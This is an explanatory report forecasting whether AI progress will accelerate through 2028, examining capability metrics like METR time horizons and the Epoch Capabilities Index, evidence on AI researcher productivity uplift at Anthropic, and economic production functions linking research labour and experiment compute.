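# Whether AI progress will speed up or slow down through 2028: researcher productivity and the supply of compute

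## What is being forecast: the pace of AI progress and its inputs

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rate at which new models become more capable. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have improved through two inputs that grew at the same time. Companies used more computing power, or compute, for each generation of models, and researchers found methods that got more capability from each unit of compute. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations or in the chips and electricity that supply them.

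AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, which could speed up the search for better methods. But more compute requires data centres, chips, memory and power stations, which take money and time to build. AI capability could therefore grow faster or more slowly between December 2026 and the end of 2028 than it did from 2024 to 2026.

### Level, pace and the choice of baseline

Models can keep improving during a slowdown in this sense. If a capability score rises by 15 points in one year and by 10 in the next, progress has slowed by a third, even though the models at the end of the second year are the best anyone has built.

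A one-off jump in level can also look like a faster pace. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Only the steeper rise is a change of pace, and it lasts only as long as its causes do. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

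METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, considers what would happen if a period of rapid growth in this measure ended. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, as before, time horizons would be about ten times longer than under the old trend. If growth then returned to seven-month doublings, horizons would remain about ten times above the old trend but grow at half the pace of the previous two years.

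"Faster" also needs a "than what", and here the published figures pull in different directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the whole trend since 2024, using a revised set of tasks. The old set gave 109 days. Now imagine a future year in which the horizon doubles every 120 days:

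| Baseline | Doubling time | Pace of the imagined year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 1.75x |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 1.54x |
| Early 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 1.13x |
| Since 2024, revised tasks (METR) | 89 days | 0.74x |

The same year is a strong acceleration on the top row and a marked slowdown on the bottom one.

The most discussed measurement of 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that capability at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was growing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025. Progress was already fast in that period, since Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024. Multiplying the two accelerations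 puts Anthropic's pace in 2026 at nearly four times the industry's pace before the spring of 2024. This estimate is rough because one figure covers the whole industry and the other covers a single company's internal scores.

The years 2024 to 2026 therefore don't provide a single baseline. If progress in 2027 ran at 1.5 times the rate of 2024 and 2025, it would be faster than in most of that period but slower than what METR measured at Anthropic in 2026. Forecasters who predict "acceleration" or "slowdown" have to specify their baseline.

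### Effective compute

The most common way to combine the two inputs is to multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, which gives effective compute. Training compute is the amount of computation a company uses in the runs that produce a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability each unit of that compute produces.

Suppose a company increases its training compute fourfold in a year, while its researchers find methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. Its new model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 4 × 3 = 12 times the previous year's compute, so effective compute has grown 12x. The growth rates multiply because the better methods apply to all the compute, including what was added.

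Doubling the pace from 12x a year means fitting two years' growth, 12 × 12 = 144x, into one. If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36x that year instead of 3x. Since 36 is about 3 raised to the power 3.3, efficiency progress would have to be about 3.3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this argument about Anthropic and arrives at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. The exact number depends on how much of past growth came from efficiency.

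If growth in training compute dropped from 4x to 2x a year and efficiency kept improving at 3x a year, effective compute would grow 6x a year instead of 12x. That is still very fast growth, but it is a pace of only 0.72x, because 6 is 12 raised to the power 0.72.

The fourfold figure is realistic because training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. The threefold figure is only for illustration, as algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Forecasters use effective compute anyway. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Starting from 12x a year, that would mean about 1,700x a year (12³).

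The two factors being multiplied, compute and algorithmic efficiency, are not independent. Epoch AI argues that the most important algorithmic advances have been general methods for using more compute, and cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to develop them. If that is right, slower compute growth would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing efficiency gains.

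### Where the compute goes

Besides training models, a company uses its chips to test research ideas before a final training run (experiment compute) and to run finished models for users (serving compute). All three uses draw on largely the same stock of hardware. A company can temporarily give training a larger share by taking chips from serving or experiments, but it then earns less revenue or develops fewer new methods. AI agents that do research also run on chips, so the labour they add depends on compute too.

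The largest training runs can also grow faster than the world's stock of chips for some years. *AI in 2030* projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow about 2.3x a year, about half the growth rate of the largest training runs. This is possible because a single frontier run, while it lasts, has used only about 2.5% of that capacity, though that share cannot rise forever.

Experiment compute is the least familiar of the uses, but perhaps the most important for this question, because researchers use it to find better algorithms. Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training data would help. She trains two small models with equal compute, one on the old mix and one on the new. If the new one scores better, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, since many changes that help small models don't help large ones. She then plots score against compute for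 each mix to see how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If the new mix needs half as much, she has found a 2x "compute multiplier", the term Anthropic has used for such gains. The company uses the new mix in its next large training run, along with other changes that tested well. Two multipliers of 1.5x combine to give 2.25x, provided their gains don't overlap.

An AI assistant can very quickly suggest the data mix for a training experiment, write the code and analyse the results, but the training runs themselves still need chips and time. Better judgement about which experiments to run would make the available compute go further, though the remaining experiments would still need some of it.

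### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Nobody can observe capability directly, and an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is useful only for a short time before models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and assume that

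$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since put the number of benchmarks at 41.

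The ECI can compare a model from 2021 with one from 2026, even though the two may share no informative test, because models from the years between have taken some of the same tests as each. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI has set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. On the ECI, pace means points gained per year.

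Because the S-curve flattens near the top, scores barely distinguish between models that solve nearly everything. On a benchmark with slope 1, raising a model's capability from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it lifts the score from 50% to 73%. Going from five units above to six lifts it only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and a few faulty questions would affect the score by more than that. The index then depends on new, harder tests, on which most models score close to zero at first. Ho and colleagues note that the fit tends to overestimate a benchmark's difficulty when scores are that low.

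Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that the index assumes an S-curve, and this assumption determines how large the gap between two models is. The index is therefore better at ranking models than at showing how fast they improve. People also design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a change in benchmark design could be mistaken for a change in the models. Lewis grants that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. His point about benchmark design is stronger, so a change in the ECI's slope needs support from other kinds of evidence.

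### The time horizon

METR bases its time horizon on tasks rather than exam questions, using a procedure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it estimates the time instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40 minutes.

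A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee familiar with the code.

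Pace here means doublings of the time horizon per year, and some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models moved through most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the growth of the horizon in those years probably overstates how much they improved.

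Saturation affects the time horizon more than the ECI because there are so few long tasks. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies beyond the task lengths METR has tested, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move it a long way. The revised set of January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31. By February METR (2026) was calling the set "nearly saturated". In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. METR has also warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

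METR responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

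Performance on real work may lag the benchmark even further. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would affect estimates of the level of capability but not of its pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

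### How the inputs connect

AI assistance enters at the start of the research process, where it helps researchers get more done. This effect is usually measured as researcher uplift, which is how many times faster they work with AI than without it. Their extra output improves algorithmic efficiency only if they can test their ideas in experiments. The supply of chips, memory, data centres and electricity limits both these experiments and the size of the training runs that use their results. Better models then give researchers more help, and the process repeats with a larger uplift and any compute added in the meantime.

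## How much AI raises the productivity of AI researchers

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is to allow it on some tasks, forbid it on others and compare how long the tasks take. METR ran a trial like this between February and June 2025 with 16 software developers, who were experienced contributors to open-source projects but not AI researchers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded their hours. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

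The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence from 2026 is people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' time per task by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because developers left out some of the tasks that AI would help with most. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers didn't want to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an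 hour may also have put them off. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so the hours they recorded for a single task were less informative than before.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a pattern that fits this explanation: the speed-up was 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks they held back were presumably more often of that kind, but the data doesn't show how much faster AI would have made them. METR concluded that the trial no longer gave a reliable signal and began redesigning it.

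### Time saved and value added

Another approach is to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. METR (2026) did this using records of coding sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have taken them 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain and considers the true gain substantially lower.

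The reason is that people choose different tasks when some tasks become quicker to do. A researcher with an AI agent might build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour. Without the agent, the dashboard would have taken a week, so she would have made a simple chart instead. Counting this as a week saved overstates the benefit, because she would never have spent that week on a dashboard. Her research improves only by as much as the dashboard is more useful than the chart. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of the engineering time that AI saves.

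METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, according to Angels Den. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably more interested in AI tools than most, but even they reported a much smaller gain in value than in speed.

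### What eight times as much code implies

Most of the public data on AI researchers' productivity comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

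Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what the figure would imply for researcher uplift. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version of his model, research output is

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work at all, so $q_o$ stays the same. If code output rises by a factor $M$, the uplift is then $M^{\beta}$. With $M = 8$ and half of the time spent coding, that is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8x.

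This version of the model fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. A low elasticity means that more code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, and a high one means that code can largely replace the thinking. Kwa doesn't know the right value for AI research, so he tried a range:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
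|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes between rows because each row assumes the same 8x increase in code. If the elasticity is low, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they can write eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If the elasticity is high, they code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up is enough. Kwa considers the top row implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more. The uplifts are also similar partly by luck, since the elasticity makes almost no difference when code increases by about 7.4x. It would matter more if code had risen 3x or 30x.

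The result depends much more on $\beta$, which Kwa set at one half because most people he asked found that reasonable. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the simple formula gives exactly 2x.

A bigger problem is that the extra code may be worth less than the old code. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code that large training runs depend on, and when Kwa includes this in the model, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI also tends to use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the 8x rise in code per person by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4x, which lowers the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was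 2.5x its old level, before it rose to 8x.

Some AI-written code works but barely advances research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. His model allows for extra code becoming less valuable, but it also assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research. They may instead write more code because it has become easy and fun. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains once the excess is cut adds nothing, then useful code has risen 2.7x and the uplift is about 1.6x.

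Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Anything from about 1.5x to 3x seems compatible with the 8x figure, depending mostly on how valuable the additional code is. Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate it.

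Ryan Greenblatt responded to the 4x figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His main complaint was that nobody outside the company could tell what "4x" meant. He distinguishes several possible meanings:

- AI is as useful as making everyone at the company work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. He calls this serial labour acceleration.
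- AI is as useful as hiring three more people like each current employee. This is worth much less, because a larger staff can't always split up a problem that one faster person could solve.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if AI adds little, because people chose last week's work knowing that AI would do much of it.

Greenblatt thinks serial labour acceleration is the most useful measure, and Kwa's model also estimates it. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55x at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He suspected that well-informed employees would give an answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he came to believe the figure was 4x, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would move from four years away to about 1.3.

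Anthropic says the poll asked about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards. But "output" can still mean code, experiments or findings, and these haven't grown by the same amount.

In May 2026, METR criticised the methods of a different and much smaller Anthropic survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who saw a 1% chance would have chosen the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance. The survey's title and introduction also told employees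 that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. When five people first gave answers that implied a more capable model, Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and METR thought this could push answers downwards.

Those flaws would make a model look weaker than it is, whereas the 4x poll probably erred in the other direction. But METR's own trials also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and this doubt applies equally to the 4x poll.

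Such estimates may also become less accurate over time. Someone who hasn't written code by hand for six months has little recent experience to compare with, and people who give more of their work to AI also take on more tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

### From one researcher to a whole company

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for planning, discussion, reviewing the code and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days. A researcher who considers only the coding might report a 10x speed-up, but the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

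In a company, different people often do different parts of the work. If engineers write three times as much code and their reviewers work at the old pace, most of the new code waits for review. Anthropic has already run into this problem and describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Its employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. This would have given the company seven times the labour of its employees alone if agent hours were as good as employee hours and needed no supervision, but people have to decide what the agents do and check what they produce. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Many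 have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is itself new work.

Companies can ease some of these bottlenecks. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks proposed code changes before engineers merge them. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. An organisation can therefore gain more productivity from the same models as people rearrange their work around them.

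Some of the most impressive time savings from AI do little to speed up research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of extra labour would overstate how much AI raised the company's productivity.

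Experiments also limit the speedup because they still need chips and time. This is partly why Anthropic could report a median productivity multiplier of 4x in its staff poll but write in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with 2024 and most of 2025.

### Tests of research skill

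Tests with a fixed task and a score don't rely on people to judge their own productivity. AI does best on those where the goal is already set. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. But the comparison with people is fair, since they start from the same code.

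Anthropic has also given agents a research problem without telling them which experiments to run. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

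To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026. But the researcher had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so it was easy to improve on. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been good, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models are improving, but doesn't establish that any has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

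### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its own research AI carries out. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as AI-led when Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

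A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale that Epoch AI proposed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this automation index as something the public can track over time.

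The index is a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up researchers. If the AI-led tasks had previously taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, since supervision takes time. The threshold for counting a task as AI-led can also exaggerate change. If Claude was close to leading many kinds of tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved all of them into the AI-led category by August. Anthropic also relies on Claude to rate Claude's own contribution. The index is more useful for showing the direction of change and that people still take part in all of the research.

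### Which tasks speed up most

AI has sped up coding the most, followed by running experiments once someone has decided what to test. The speedup now extends to some quite vague engineering problems. By May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. In one case a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

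AI saves researchers the least time on choosing research questions and deciding whether to believe the answers. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher said that Mythos had better research taste than any earlier model but was still "not as good as your average researcher", perhaps meaning the average at Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. According to Globaia, METR's autumn assessment found that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

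Choosing experiments within a given problem falls in between. Agents designed all the experiments in Anthropic's supervision study, but the models in its next-step test seldom improved on a good human choice. Anthropic argues that research taste could be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. It also argues that AI could greatly speed up research without such taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

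## How research labour and experiment compute combine

AI can make researchers much faster without giving them more chips for experiments. How much their research then speeds up depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute. Forecasters describe this with a production function, an economic formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Here the inputs are research labour and experiment compute, and the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency improves.

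### The Cobb-Douglas formula

Greenblatt's version, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's staff poll, is

$$S = L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

where $S$ is the speed of algorithmic progress, $L$ is labour and $E$ is experiment compute, each as a multiple of its starting value. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Labour here means serial labour acceleration, or how many times faster everyone at the company works. A 1% increase in labour raises the speed of progress by about 0.55%, and a 1% increase in experiment compute raises it by about 0.45%. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles the speed.

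If labour rises tenfold and experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5 times, as fast. A fourfold rise in labour makes it about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so a fourfold rise would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3x the labour. He thinks it would take about 8x under the model of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it had observed, which would be about 40x if its poll measured the same thing. Greenblatt considers that far too high.

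The exponents are Greenblatt's own judgement. He finds any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so ten times the labour could multiply output by anywhere from 2 to 5. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30x.

Researchers can also estimate the exponents from company spending. If a company divides its research budget well, the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much as the last dollar it spends on staff. In a Cobb-Douglas function, each exponent then equals that input's share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending at OpenAI, and use 0.67. That leaves 0.33 for labour, so ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 2.1 times the output. But a company growing as fast as OpenAI may want more good researchers than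 it can hire and train. It would then spend less on staff than they are worth, and this method would understate the value of labour.

The AI Futures Project relied on interviews and surveys instead. It estimates that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, an exponent of 0.4, which is close to Greenblatt's 0.45. It expects 100 times as many coders working in parallel to only double research effort. That is compatible with Greenblatt's seemingly much higher estimate for labour, because hiring more coders increases research effort far less than making everyone faster at everything.

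*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves research labour out of its model, so only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The paper's stated reasons are that this assumption is plausible and simplifies the model.

### When labour can't replace compute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula drops that assumption:

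$$S = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a) E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The weight $a$ is how much labour matters at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), is between labour and experiment compute here, unlike in Kwa's model, where it is between coding and other work. $\rho$ (rho) is the same elasticity in the form used in the exponents. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

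When the elasticity is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and $\rho$ is negative. The labour term $aL^{\rho}$ then shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed of progress approaches a ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes.

If the elasticity is 0.5, which makes $\rho$ equal to −1, and Greenblatt's weights stay the same, ten times the labour with the same experiment compute gives a speed of $1/(0.55/10 + 0.45)$, or about 2x. Even unlimited labour would give only $1/0.45$, or about 2.2x. If labour and compute are strict complements, meaning each unit of research needs a fixed amount of both, extra labour adds nothing.

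| Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 0.83 | 3.1x | 7.5x | 54x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5x | 13x | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 5.1x | 41x | no ceiling |

Unless labour and compute are close to strict complements, the elasticity will matter more for full automation, when labour would grow enormously, than it does for the uplifts of 2026. At an uplift of 2.5x, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, every elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58 gives a speed between about 1.5x and 1.8x. Raising the labour exponent in the Cobb-Douglas formula from 0.33 to 0.7 makes a bigger difference, increasing the speed from about 1.4x to 1.9x.

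### Estimates from AI companies' data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. If it can't, cheaper compute should have changed that ratio very little. For a company that minimises its costs, the relationship is

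$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is their pay and $r$ is the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads to about 2% more compute per employee.

The data covered 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this estimate, labour is a very good substitute for compute.

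But an experiment on a model a tenth the size of the company's largest needs more compute as the largest model grows. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company has the compute to run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments are strict complements.

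They repeated both versions with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Something else, such as more productive researchers, may have raised both pay and the use of compute. To account for this, the estimate in the last row uses only the variation in pay that follows from local wages for skilled workers, which an AI company's research is unlikely to affect.

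The estimates in the raw-compute column are less consistent than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity from well above 1 to slightly below it. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the elasticity for that period could also be below 1.

The near-frontier column has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute. It came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant. The estimate then depends on how headcount moved with prices, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be "badly wrong".

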